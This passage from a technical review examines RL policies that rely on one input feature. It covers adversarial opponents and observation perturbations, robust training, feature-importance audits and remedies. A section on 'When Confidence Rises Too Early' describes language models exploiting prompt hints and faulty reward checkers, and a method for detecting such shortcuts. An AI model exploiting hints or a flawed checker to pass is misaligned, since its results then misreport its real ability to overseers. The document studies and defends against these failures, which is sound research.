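The runner won 99% of games against the contorted blocker when it could not see where the blocker was. It was therefore physically able to get past, and when it could see the blocker, it lost because of how its policy responded to the blocker's position. Hiding the opponent had the opposite effect in Pong, where it made the agent play much worse.

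The 31-point drop against the normal blocker shows that the opponent's position is also useful, since a runner needs an active blocker's position to avoid it. In Pong, by contrast, agents trained without the opponent's position played just as well. The runner's result is more like that of the robot that needed its joint readings when a wall hid the target from its camera. The drop may be smaller for a runner trained without the input from the start, since this runner was trained with it.

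The test shows that an opponent can decide the outcome through one group of inputs while the runner's other inputs work normally. It does not show single-feature reliance in the strict sense, because the masked input consists of many joint positions, and Gleave and colleagues did not test which of them mattered. The runner also needs the readings of its own body to run.

The percentages are for only one trained runner, although Gleave and colleagues report a similar trend in the other games. Masking is not a general defense, because the contorted blocker had learned to exploit a runner that could see it, and a blocker trained against the masked runner might learn to obstruct it physically.

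### Unfamiliar input is not enough

Unfamiliar behavior alone did not defeat the victims in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games. Gleave and colleagues tested the victims against two opponents unlike those in training, one that moved at random and one that did not move its joints. Both won less than 1% of those games. They won up to half the games in Kick and Defend, so the evidence there is weaker.

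Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks and estimated how likely it would be against a normal opponent. The trained adversaries produced the least likely activity, but the activity against random opponents was only slightly more likely. Unusual activity alone therefore does not explain the losses either. The adversaries had found particular postures that led the victims to act badly.

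The same control experiment matters in team games, where the attacker may take over one of the agent's teammates. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that making one team member act at random was enough to raise the failure rate sharply. A team may therefore fail because it lost a useful member, rather than because the other members were misled by what they saw.

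Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is more vulnerable when the opponent controls more of its inputs. Adversaries did much worse when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies, for which the opponent's position takes up 15 inputs instead of 24. Changing the body also changed how easily the victim falls over, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of inputs.

Retraining the runner against the contorted blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner retrained only on this blocker lost its ability to play against the normal one. Against a runner retrained on both, the normal blocker won 57% of games, up from 48% against the original runner. New blockers trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the contorted blocker had at first. But they won by tripping the runner, so retraining may have removed the original weakness without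 making the runner hard to beat.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a related failure in a much stronger player. An adversary got a Go program to pass too early, which ended the game at a point that favored the adversary. After its last move, the program estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of the time. The researchers conjecture that these games were very different from its self-play games. Nobody altered the program's observations, which showed the whole board correctly. The result does not show dependence on one feature, because the adversary could influence the entire arrangement of stones.

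### Directions that change many decisions

Researchers have also studied direct changes to an agent's observations, which are often too small for a person to see. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested whether the same change would disrupt an agent in different situations and even in different games. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an environment.)

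An image can be treated as a long list of pixel values, and a direction v says how much to raise or lower each of them. Korkmaz calls v a high-sensitivity direction if, for some small step size ε,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R \mid a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t + \epsilon v)\right] \ll \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\right]$$

where R is the total reward, while a random change of the same size has almost no effect. Korkmaz computed a direction from a single image and then added the same change to every image in another episode. The table shows the loss on a scale where 0 is the agent's normal score and 1 is the score from always taking the worst action:

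| Change to every image | BankHeist | RoadRunner | JamesBond | CrazyClimber | TimePilot | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Direction from the same game | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Direction from another game | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.95 |

These figures come from one method of computing the direction. With a second method, directions from another game did no more damage than random noise in three of the six games, so the sharing between games is less general than it appears from the table.

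The changes often pushed different decisions toward the same action. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the decisions that changed went to a single action, and in JamesBond 35% did. Korkmaz takes this as evidence that the directions correspond to "non-robust features", which are patterns that help a policy choose actions in training but that tiny changes can alter. Korkmaz adds that a direction could still correspond to a non-robust feature without such a shift, since the same feature could lead to different actions in different situations.

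A policy can be highly sensitive to changes in one direction of its input without relying on a meaningful feature. Suppose a policy adds up 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by either +0.01 or −0.01, and chooses between two actions by the sign of the total. Raising every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01 moves the total by 1. Raising or lowering each pixel by 0.01 at random typically moves the total by only about 0.01, and changing a single pixel by that amount moves it by 0.0001. The policy therefore relies on no single pixel, and it need not rely on any one object in the image.

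A Pong agent that follows the opponent's paddle depends on a feature that the opponent can change by moving. A sensitive direction, however, consists of slight changes across the image that usually don't correspond to any arrangement of objects, so an opponent would probably need access to the image itself to produce them.

### Training against the worst observation

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave direct manipulation a formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An adversary ν replaces the true state s with a reported state ν(s). The policy acts on the report, but the environment responds according to the true state. The adversary may only choose reports from a set B(s), which usually contains the states where no input differs from its true value by more than ε. The aim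 is to find the policy with the highest return against its worst adversary:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\nu:\,\nu(s)\in B(s)} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t))\right]$$

Zhang and colleagues show that a policy that is optimal without an adversary can do very badly by this standard. In their three-state example, the adversary swaps the reports so that this policy always acts wrongly and earns nothing. A random policy still earns some reward because it ignores the reports. They also prove that there may be no policy that is best from every starting state.

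Simply training on altered observations worked poorly. When the researchers altered half of PPO's training steps for a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, its reward without an attack fell from 3,168 to 174. They therefore added a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \kappa \sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)$$

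Here D measures how much the action probabilities change, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty trains the policy to act almost the same way on any report the adversary is allowed to give.

The justification for the penalty is a theorem that limits the loss of return to a constant times the largest change in action probabilities. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) correct the constant to 2 max|R| / (1 − γ)², where max|R| is the largest absolute reward in one step, and multiply it by the average change instead of the largest. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the constant is 20,000. Any two policies' returns differ by at most 200, so the theorem is useful only if the action probabilities change by less than 0.01 on average. It explains why the penalty should help, but it gives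 little assurance about a particular policy.

### The cost in ordinary performance

In the original experiments, the penalty slightly lowered ordinary reward in one of six comparisons with standard PPO and raised it in the other five. With a humanoid robot, one version of the method raised ordinary reward from 5,271 to 6,624 and reward under the strongest attack from 884 to 6,074.

Optimizing the worst case directly is more expensive. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, compared ordinary PPO with training against the strongest adversary they could compute. They also tested a two-level method of their own. Each cell gives the return without an attack, then the lowest average return under any of six attacks:

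| Simulated robot | Ordinary training | Strongest adversary | Two-level method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest adversary lowered ordinary returns by 32% to 72%. Li and colleagues attribute this to optimization rather than to a conflict between robustness and ordinary returns. The adversary sharply lowers the value of any policy that is easy to mislead, so gradient ascent has trouble getting past such policies to better ones and can stop at a cautious policy that earns little. In a two-state example, about a third of starting policies ended up at such a solution.

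One two-level method uses an adversary that tries to change the policy's action probabilities as much as possible, rather than to minimize its return. The method also mixes in ordinary training, and it recovered most or all of the lost performance.

Li and colleagues' claim that the two goals agree depends on the assumption that the adversary's changes never alter which action is best. This is plausible for slight sensor noise. But if an opponent can make a blocker on the left look as if it is on the right, the same reported position can require opposite actions, and robustness may then mean giving up some performance when there is no attack.

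Measured robustness also depends on how thoroughly researchers search for attacks. For the two-legged robot Walker2d, Zhang and colleagues reported that the return of a policy trained with their penalty fell from 4,912 to 2,468 under the strongest of five attacks. When Li and colleagues trained their own policies with the same method, the return fell from 4,875 to 997 under six attacks. Andam and colleagues tested each method against 2,328 attackers with different settings, and the return fell from 6,129 to 401. The policies differed between studies, so the number of attackers may not explain the whole difference, but the early figures probably overstated robustness.

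Andam and colleagues got better results by treating robustness as a constraint. Their method limits the loss under attack to, for example, 20% of the ordinary return, and automatically strengthens the penalty when the estimated loss exceeds that limit. In Walker2d, the best version scored 5,585 normally and 4,644 under the worst attack. In Hopper, the best version scored 2,617 normally and 1,487 under attack, while the policy trained with the original penalty scored 3,555 and 1,129. The 20% limit was only a target during training, and the Hopper policy lost 43% of its return under attack.

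### What a small bound leaves out

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that most of this research assumes the reported state is close to the true one. Zhang and colleagues introduced this limit because an adversary that could report any state would make the problem trivial. They also distinguish their model from a two-player game, in which both players see the true state and the opponent's actions change it.

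A policy can satisfy this kind of robustness while relying on a single feature. Suppose a feature is −1 when left is correct and +1 when right is correct, and the policy goes right whenever the feature is above zero. If the adversary can change the feature by at most 0.1, the action never changes and the penalty is zero. But an opponent who can switch the feature between −1 and +1 can choose every action the policy takes.

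A DQN agent that Zhang and colleagues trained with their penalty still scored a perfect 21 in Pong when an attacker could change each pixel's brightness by 1/255 of its range. Moving the opponent's paddle changes some pixels far more than that, so the score does not show how the agent would play if the paddle stood still. The penalty may also give only limited protection against direct changes to the image. Korkmaz found that changing the image along a sensitive direction computed from an ordinary Pong agent reduced an agent trained with this kind of penalty to the worst possible score. Korkmaz limited the total size of the change to the image instead of the change to each pixel, so the attack may have gone beyond what the training covered.

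Enlarging B(s) to include every value the opponent can produce would close this gap, but the penalty would then push the policy to act the same for all of them, and so to ignore the feature. In You Shall Not Pass, this would resemble masking the blocker's position, which protected the runner from the contorted blocker but made it lose far more often to the normal one.

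## How reliance on one feature is measured

In the game You Shall Not Pass, Gleave and colleagues masked the opponent's position because they suspected the runner depended on it. Without such a suspicion, a researcher has to disturb each feature in turn and compare the effects on the policy's decisions or its return. Different ways of disturbing a feature can give different results for the same policy.

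### Ablation, pruning and permutation

Ablation removes or blanks a feature. If J(π) is the average return of policy π, and c is a fixed value that replaces feature i in every observation, the importance of the feature is

$$A_i = J(\pi) - J(\pi \mid o_i = c)$$

Feature pruning removes input i from the network by setting W<sub>ji</sub>, the weight between input i and unit j of the first layer, to 0 for every j. The network then computes what it would if the input were always zero, so pruning is the same as ablation with c = 0. Zero may be an ordinary value for a cue that varies between −1 and +1, but it is an extreme value for a patient's blood pressure.

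Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, shuffles a feature's values across observations. Each value is realistic, but it now appears in the wrong situation:

$$P_i = J(\pi) - J(\pi \mid o_i \leftarrow o_i')$$

Here o<sub>i</sub>′ is the value of feature i in another observation chosen at random. With either method, researchers can also count changed actions instead of measuring lost return. Gross used both measures on the sepsis policy, measuring survival after pruning and counting changed treatments after permutation.

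### Scores for the four-cue example

In the four-cue example, a shuffled cue is right half the time. Shuffling the strong cue therefore has the same effect as replacing it with a coin flip: the policy that copies it falls from 0.90 to 0.50, and the best policy from 0.91 to 0.658. Shuffling one weak cue does not affect the copying policy, and the best policy then scores

$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.5 \times 0.3^2) + 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.7^2 = 0.884$$

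which is a drop of 0.026. To calculate the effect of pruning, suppose that the network adds up the cues, with −1 for left and +1 for right, and weights each by the logarithm of its odds. All these figures are arithmetic on an invented task, not published results.

| Change to the input | Copies the strong cue | Best policy in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Strong cue shuffled | 0.50 | 0.658 |
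| One weak cue shuffled | 0.90 | 0.884 |
| Strong cue pruned | 0.50 | 0.784 |
| One weak cue pruned | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The best policy's score drops twice as much when the strong cue is shuffled as when it is pruned. Pruning removes the cue's influence, as if the feature were missing, so the policy follows the majority of the weak cues. When shuffling makes the cue uninformative, the policy still gives it more weight than two weak cues, even though it is often wrong. Neither test measures the worst case, in which an adversary makes the strong cue always wrong and the best policy scores 0.343.

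The drops can be combined into one number that describes how concentrated the policy's reliance is. Divide each drop by their total to get shares p<sub>i</sub>, then calculate the entropy of the shares:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

For the copying policy, the strong cue has the whole share, so H is 0. For the best policy, the drops are 0.252 for the strong cue and 0.026 for each weak cue, or 0.330 in total. The shares are 0.764 and three times 0.079, which gives

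$$H = 0.764 \times 0.270 + 3 \times 0.079 \times 2.54 \approx 0.81 \text{ nats}$$

With four features, entropy is highest when all the shares are equal, at ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The result depends on how the features were disturbed. For the same policy, the drops from pruning would give 0.70 nats. Low entropy is not necessarily a fault, because a thermostat that responds only to temperature also has an entropy of 0.

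### How importance scores can mislead

Shuffling a feature's values can create impossible observations, such as patient records with contradictory entries. A network's output on such data may be arbitrary, and *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) identifies this as a major source of error in permutation scores.

*TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test for whether shuffling a feature moves data points too far from comparable data for its importance score to be trusted. It adds an artificial feature that is independent of all the others, shuffles it, and measures how far the altered points lie from comparable data. If shuffling a real feature moves the points significantly farther than shuffling the artificial one does, the real feature's importance score is suspect. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) restricts the shuffle so that the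 altered points stay close to the original data, and reports that this identifies the important variables much more reliably.

A restricted shuffle, which preserves correlations between features, can hide an agent's dependence on one of them. In Pong, such a shuffle would keep the opponent's paddle near the ball, so an agent that followed the paddle would still play well. The LazyEnemy variant breaks this correlation by keeping the opponent still, which is unfamiliar to the agent but possible in the game.

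Another solution is to shuffle the feature and then train a new model. This avoids testing a network on data unlike its training data, but it measures how much the feature adds to the best achievable score rather than how much an existing policy relies on it. In the four-cue example, the best new policy trained with the strong cue shuffled would reach 0.784, which is 0.126 below the best score with the cue intact. The existing copying policy loses 0.40 when the cue is shuffled.

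Shuffling one feature at a time can also understate the importance of correlated features. Suppose a policy receives the strong cue from three identical sensors and follows the majority. Shuffling one sensor never changes the majority, so each sensor has a measured importance of zero, although shuffling all three together would lower the score to 0.50.

Averaging a feature's effect over all states can hide the few states in which it determines the action. If a robot needs its camera in only a few steps, shuffling the images may change few of its actions but make every attempt fail. Rare mistakes also add up over an episode. If shuffling a feature causes a fatal mistake in 1% of steps, the policy gets through 200 steps only about 13% of the time.

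Conversely, changing an action does not always change the return. In the four-cue example, shuffling a weak cue changes 6.5% of the best policy's decisions but lowers its score by only 2.6 points, because some of the changes correct mistakes. In a maze with several equally short routes, a feature could determine the agent's route without affecting its reward.

### Exact survival probabilities for the sepsis policy

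Researchers usually have to estimate return from a sample of episodes, so a small drop may be due to chance. Gross avoided this problem with probabilistic model checking, which calculates the exact probability of an event in a mathematical model.

The software, COOL-MC, starts from the beginning of treatment and looks up which treatment the policy chooses in each state. It then adds every state that treatment can lead to, with its probability. Because the policy chooses only one treatment per state, the resulting model has 35,045 transitions, compared with 112,821 in the full benchmark. A model checker uses this model to calculate the probability of survival. To measure a feature's importance, COOL-MC prunes the feature, rebuilds the model and recalculates that probability.

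Gross also labeled each state with its most important feature, so that the model checker could compute probabilities over a patient's whole course of treatment. The probability of reaching at least one state where the previous fluid dose ranked first was 1. This adds little to the finding that it ranked first in 93.4% of states. The probability that it ranked first throughout a patient's treatment would be more informative.

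The drop in survival also has to be judged against the largest drop the benchmark allows. 63.3% of patients survive even under the worst policy, so no disturbance could lower this policy's survival rate by more than 24.2 percentage points. In some states, several treatments are equally good, so changing the treatment there would not lower survival.

The calculations are exact only for the model, whose probabilities come from records of patients treated between 2001 and 2012. The method also requires a fixed set of actions and a policy without memory, and it becomes impractical when there are many states.

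### Importance for each action

A single score for the whole policy can hide a feature that matters for only one action. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, measured importance separately for each action. In one of their tasks, two simulated robots deliver requested shelves in a warehouse. The researchers recorded what the robots observed and did, and a program searched for short rules that would explain the moves, such as "go forward if you are carrying nothing and a requested shelf is just ahead". They then defined the coverage of feature f as

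$$\phi(f) = \frac{\text{number of conditions that mention } f}{\text{number of conditions in all the rules}}$$

Counting only the rules for one action gives a feature's importance for that action. For example, the position of a requested shelf was much more prominent in the rules for loading than in the policy as a whole.

This measure describes the extracted rules, which matched less than 30% of the robots' moves even at the end of training. It also gives a condition the same weight whether its rule applies constantly or almost never. Permutation can be used for single actions without extracting rules, by counting how often shuffling a feature changes the policy's choice on observations where it chose a particular action.

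### ReCCoVER: comparing the policy with alternatives

A policy may fail after a disturbance because the task has become harder or impossible, so *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) checks whether a policy that uses different features would have succeeded.

One method first finds critical states, where the policy's expected return is higher than in any state one step away. These usually come just before a reward. In each critical state, the method changes the value of one feature at a time and keeps only the changes that produce states the policy has rarely or never visited. It then runs the policy for a few steps from each altered state.

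For comparison, the method trains a second network that hides a random subset of features in each episode and so learns a separate policy for each subset. It flags a critical state if one of these policies does much better than the original there:

$$R^k(\text{altered state}, \pi) \ll R^k(\text{altered state}, \pi_{G})$$

where R<sup>k</sup> is the return over k steps and π<sub>G</sub> is the policy that uses only the features in G. If every subset fails, the altered task is probably too hard, and the method does not flag the state.

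Gajcin and Dusparic tested this method on a taxi that picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. They added an input describing the passenger, which normally predicted the destination, and randomized the destination input during training so that the policy would rely on the description. The method found 16 critical states and flagged four of them, one for each possible destination, where the taxi was about to drop off its passenger. It flagged none of the pick-up states, where the destination does not matter.

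In a second test, a car copied the vehicle in front and ignored the traffic light. The method flagged one of two critical states, in which the light was red but the vehicle in front kept driving. A policy that ignored that vehicle's movement stopped correctly. However, this policy could not replace the original everywhere, because a car must also respond to the vehicle in front to avoid hitting it. Whether a feature is misleading can therefore depend on the situation.

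In both tests, the researchers had created the dependence themselves, so the results show that the method can find a known fault but don't show how often it would find an unknown one. They also chose which subsets of features to train on, and identified the problematic situations by hand. They used four of the 32 possible subsets of the taxi's five features. The sepsis policy has 47 features, which gives about 141 trillion possible subsets.

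### Early answer commitment in language models

A hint in a prompt can be hard to disturb if nobody knows what it is. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, instead look for signs of a shortcut in how a language model reaches its answer. (A different group, whose first author is also named Zhang, trained policies to withstand altered observations.)

Under one counterfactual definition, an answer is a shortcut if it passes the check when a hint or a fault in the checker is present but fails when the hint or fault is removed. For hints, this is like comparing an agent's behavior on a prompt with and without a tag. If the model answers only once in each condition, chance can also produce an apparent shortcut. A model that solves a problem half the time, with or without the hint, would meet the definition in a quarter of cases.

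To detect shortcuts without removing the hint, the researchers interrupt the model after each step of its written reasoning and make it begin its answer. If p<sub>t</sub>(v) is the probability of token v as the first token of the answer after step t, the model's commitment is

$$C_t = \sum_v p_t(v) \ln p_t(v)$$

This is zero if the model is certain of the token and negative otherwise. The method plots C<sub>t</sub> over the reasoning and measures the area under the curve. A large area means the model committed to an answer early, so the later reasoning may only justify it.

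Zhang and colleagues tested three models, each with three or four billion parameters, in three conditions. In the first, the prompt said that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain value. In the second, the models had trained with GRPO on prompts that contained the answer in a less obvious form, such as the question's number. In the third, the checker used in training also accepted certain wrong answers, such as any multiple of 5. The table gives the lowest and highest results for the three models. Each result is the probability that a random shortcut answer scores higher than a random answer reached without a shortcut, so guessing would give 0.5.

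| Source of the shortcut | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's hint | 0.78–0.83 | 0.64–0.71 |
| Less obvious hint | 0.86–0.94 | 0.69–0.77 |
| Faulty checker | 0.90–0.95 | 0.70–0.77 |

Detection was worse for code, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the longer answers. The fault in the checker is outside the prompt, so exploiting it is not reliance on an input feature. The mathematics questions were also selected to be difficult. On easy questions, early commitment alone would be weaker evidence of a shortcut, because the model might already know the answer. The method does not identify the hint, so researchers still have to find it by changing parts of the prompt.

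### Tracking importance during training

How much a policy relies on each feature can change while its return stays nearly constant. In the four-cue example, the policy's preferred actions match the best policy in the first stage of training, follow the strong cue alone in the second, and match the best policy again in the third. The entropy of its permutation importance would go from 0.81 to 0 and back to 0.81, while the score of those actions would go only from 0.91 to 0.90 and back.

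*When Models Stop Listening* (Abdul, 2025) recommends tracking a similar entropy for machine-learning models in general and treating a fall in it as a warning. This entropy is calculated from SHAP values, which divide the credit for a single prediction among the features. The essay describes a fraud detector that based almost 90% of its predictions on two fields and missed new kinds of fraud. It gives no data for this case and reports no experiment, so the recommendation is a practitioner's untested suggestion. It also does not discuss reinforcement learning.

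A related measure is the mutual information between an agent's state and its actions. Reid, Hafez and Nazeri (2025), in *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning*, found that it rose from 0.84 to 2.83 bits over 200,000 steps of training a simulated robot arm with PPO. They interpret this as increasingly selective attention to relevant patterns.

The mutual information between state and action cannot detect reliance on one feature, because it treats the state as a whole. In the four-cue example, the copying policy and the best policy both choose left and right equally often, and the cues fully determine their choices, so the mutual information is exactly 1 bit for both. Calculating it separately for each feature would not fix this, since a feature that the policy ignores can still correlate with its actions.

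The best example of tracking is the test by Suau and colleagues in the maze with the colored signal. The signal's influence disappeared near the goals but grew at the start of the maze. A single average over the whole maze could have hidden both changes.

### A procedure for auditing a policy

An audit can combine these methods in the following order:

1. List the features that could become uninformative, go missing or come under someone else's control in use. Heavy reliance on a feature matters only if one of these could happen.
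2. Collect observations from the trained policy, from other policies and from varied starting states. A policy's own routine may never lead to the situations in which a neglected feature matters.
3. Measure the correlations between features. Disturb each feature alone, then disturb strongly correlated features together, in case they hide each other.
4. Count the changed actions for each disturbance, separately for each action and each kind of situation, and look at the states with the largest effects.
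5. Run the policy with the disturbance in place and measure the loss of return, using the same situations with and without it. In the four-cue example, the drop from shuffling a weak cue would reach twice its standard error after about 380 decisions, compared with about 1,090 under each condition if the observations differed.
6. Test the most influential features again with changes that could really happen, such as an opponent that stands still. Also make an equally unfamiliar change to something irrelevant. If that does as much harm, the policy may be failing because the input is unfamiliar.
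7. Train another policy without the suspected feature. If it scores about as well as the original, the task does not require the feature.
8. Repeat the audit after any further training, and on policies from other training runs, because reliance can differ between runs, as it did after task scrubbing.

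## How reliance on one feature is prevented

A remedy for single-feature reliance can change the policy's inputs, its training situations, its reward, or how the optimizer updates the network. Changing the inputs can remove a misleading feature. Changing the situations or the reward means the policy earns more by using other features. Changing the optimizer helps if using those features would already earn more reward but the network fails to learn to use them.

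### Deleting an input

One remedy is to remove the feature from the input. Removing the opponent from a Pong agent's input did not worsen its performance, because the ball's position was enough to play well. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey that includes its own experiments, tests this remedy in CartPole, where an agent earns up to 500 points for balancing a pole on a cart. Four inputs describe the cart and the pole. The researchers added eight more, which indicated the best action in training but were random noise in the test. A PPO agent with all twelve inputs scored 416 under training conditions and 15 in the test, while one with only the four useful inputs scored 500 in both.

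When the pole was three times as heavy, the agent with four inputs scored 346 under training conditions, compared with 490 for the agent with twelve. The survey reports that the gap between training and test shrank by 99.8% in this case, but that measure leaves out the 29% drop in the score under training conditions. The extra inputs had probably made a difficult control problem easier.

If nobody knows which inputs are misleading, a second network can learn to blank out parts of the image. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) points out that these masking networks generalize weakly, so they may blank out the wrong parts of a new image. Gerigk and colleagues note that permanently deleting an input also removes information that other tasks may need.

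### Input dropout in the four-cue example

Input dropout hides a feature only part of the time, and its effect depends on whether the agent can tell when the feature is hidden. The following figures are calculations for the invented four-cue task, not experimental results.

Suppose that a coin flip replaces the strong cue in a share d of training steps, and the agent cannot tell when. The cue's accuracy becomes

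$$s = 0.9(1-d) + 0.5d = 0.9 - 0.4d$$

While the strong cue remains more accurate than each weak cue, the best policy overrules it only when all three weak cues disagree with it. The gain from learning the weak cues is how often this corrects a mistake minus how often it causes one:

$$0.7^3(1-s) - 0.3^3 s = 0.010 + 0.148d$$

With d = 0.4, the strong cue is right 74% of the time and the gain is 0.069, about seven times the original 0.010.

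The best policy with dropout uses the same rule as the best policy without it, so it is no more robust. Dropout at 40% strengthens the incentive to learn this policy instead of stopping at one that copies the strong cue.

Above 50%, the strong cue becomes less accurate in training than a weak one, and the best policy ignores the strong cue. At 60%, this policy scores 0.784 whatever happens to that cue, but the score on clean input drops from 0.91 to 0.784.

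In the second form of dropout, the agent can see when the strong cue is missing, so it can use that cue when it is present and the majority of the weak cues otherwise. The table gives average scores during training. The copying policy has to guess when the strong cue is visibly missing.

| Strong cue in training | Copy the strong cue | Best policy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always intact | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.010 |
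| Coin flip in 40% of steps | 0.74 | 0.809 | 0.069 |
| Coin flip in 60% of steps | 0.66 | 0.784 | 0.124 |
| Visibly missing in 40% of steps | 0.74 | 0.860 | 0.120 |

Almost all of the gain in the last row comes from the steps without the strong cue. A policy that copies the cue when it is present and follows the weak majority otherwise scores 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.784 = 0.854, which is 0.006 below the best score. This form of dropout protects against a sensor that fails visibly, since the policy still scores 0.784 in that case. It does not protect against false readings, since the policy scores 0.50 if the readings are random and 0 if they are always wrong.

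Visible dropout has an advantage over secretly replacing the strong cue with a coin flip if the policy already depends on that cue. A policy that follows the cue 99% of the time stays just as confident when the cue is secretly replaced, so the expected update to a weak cue stays at 0.004. When the cue is visibly missing, a policy that has learned nothing else chooses at random, and the expected update is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. Hiding the cue in 40% of steps therefore raises the average update to 0.042, more than ten times its value under secret replacement. Secret coin flips are more useful early in training, before the policy becomes confident.

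Hiding all features at the same rate works less well. If each of the four cues is independently replaced with a coin flip 40% of the time, the gain from learning the weak cues is only 0.021, because they become less accurate too. *The Overfocusing Bias of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) makes a similar objection to ordinary dropout in image classifiers and proposes hiding the features that a saliency map ranks highest.

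Sensor Dropout kept a simulated car driving when sensors failed. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) reports that agents trained with random parts of the input hidden reached similar or slightly better final scores on six navigation and driving tasks, although they learned more slowly at first. Hiding inputs during training therefore need not lower final performance much if the remaining inputs contain enough information.

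### Recombining states to break correlations

Varying the levels in CoinRun and using minimax regret both require training situations in which the shortcut fails. In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) construct such situations from ordinary experience. In their example, a self-driving car usually meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Brightness and traffic are correlated only because both depend on the time of day and on human activity, which the car does not observe, so an unusual event can bring heavy traffic at night.

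They model this as a decision process with an unobserved confounder c<sub>t</sub>. At each step, c<sub>t</sub> comes from a distribution P<sup>c</sup> and affects each feature of the next state, but not the reward directly. The aim is to find the policy with the best return when the confounder's distribution is as unfavorable as possible:

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in U_\sigma(P^c)} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t \;\middle|\; a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t),\; c_t \sim P_t\right]$$

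The set U<sub>σ</sub>(P<sup>c</sup>) contains the distributions within distance σ of the original. Changing the distribution can make heavy traffic common at night. This greatly changes the combination of features but still produces a realistic scene. The observations remain accurate, unlike when Zhang and colleagues train on worst-case observations. Ding and colleagues prove that an optimal policy always exists for their objective.

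They also prove that for σ above 0.5, there are problems in which this policy's worst-case return is at least T/8 higher than that of a policy trained for general changes in the environment's transitions. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so this is an eighth of the largest possible return. They constructed these problems for the proof, so it doesn't establish how often the advantage occurs in practice.

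The true confounder is unknown, so their training algorithm, RSC-SAC, only approximates the objective. It works in four steps:

1. It takes a batch of recorded states and selects some to alter.
2. In each selected state s<sub>t</sub>, it picks a random feature i and replaces its value with the value from another state s<sub>k</sub>. It chooses the state that differs most in feature i while being most similar in the other features:

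$$k = \arg\max_k \frac{\lVert s_t^i - s_k^i\rVert^2}{\lVert s_t^{-i} - s_k^{-i}\rVert^2}$$

3. A learned model predicts the next state and reward for the altered state and the recorded action. A penalty encourages the model to use few inputs for each prediction.
4. The policy trains on a mixture of real and altered experience, using SAC.

The second step resembles permutation importance but uses the altered observations for training instead of measurement. Because it picks features at random, nobody has to know which one is misleading. The step can also break causal links between features and produce impossible states, a risk that Ding and colleagues acknowledge.

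They tested the method on four driving tasks and four tasks for a robot arm, all simulated. In each, they changed a correlation between features after training. These averages over the eight tasks use a scale where ordinary SAC scores 1 under training conditions:

| Training method | Training conditions | Changed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAC | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Random noise added to states | 0.92 | 0.31 |
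| Worst-case altered observations | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| RSC-SAC | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Training against small or worst-case changes gave no protection on average, which fits the argument that a policy can withstand such changes and still rely on one feature. RSC-SAC's results ranged from 0.61 on a door-opening task to 1.04 on a driving task.

The recombined states explain only part of the improvement. In a driving task called Behavior, ordinary SAC scored 0.13 after the change and the full method scored 1.02. The method scored 0.66 without the recombination and 0.41 without the learned model. In a separate test, a penalty on the weights of SAC's first layer helped when one of the correlated features was irrelevant to the task, but not when the task needed both.

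Altering 20% to 70% of the data worked well. Altering 1% gave no protection, and above 80% performance fell under both conditions. The method needs a list of separate features, and Ding and colleagues did not test it on images. They designed the eight tasks themselves, and they measured returns but not how much the policies relied on each feature.

*Causal Policy Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later adapted SAC differently, by statistically adjusting for confounders. It reports that the adapted version achieved higher returns than ordinary SAC in tests with and without confounders, although confounders lowered the performance of both.

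For correlations that come from the agent's own routine, more exploration and updates based on the advantage function address the cause more directly.

### Changing the reward

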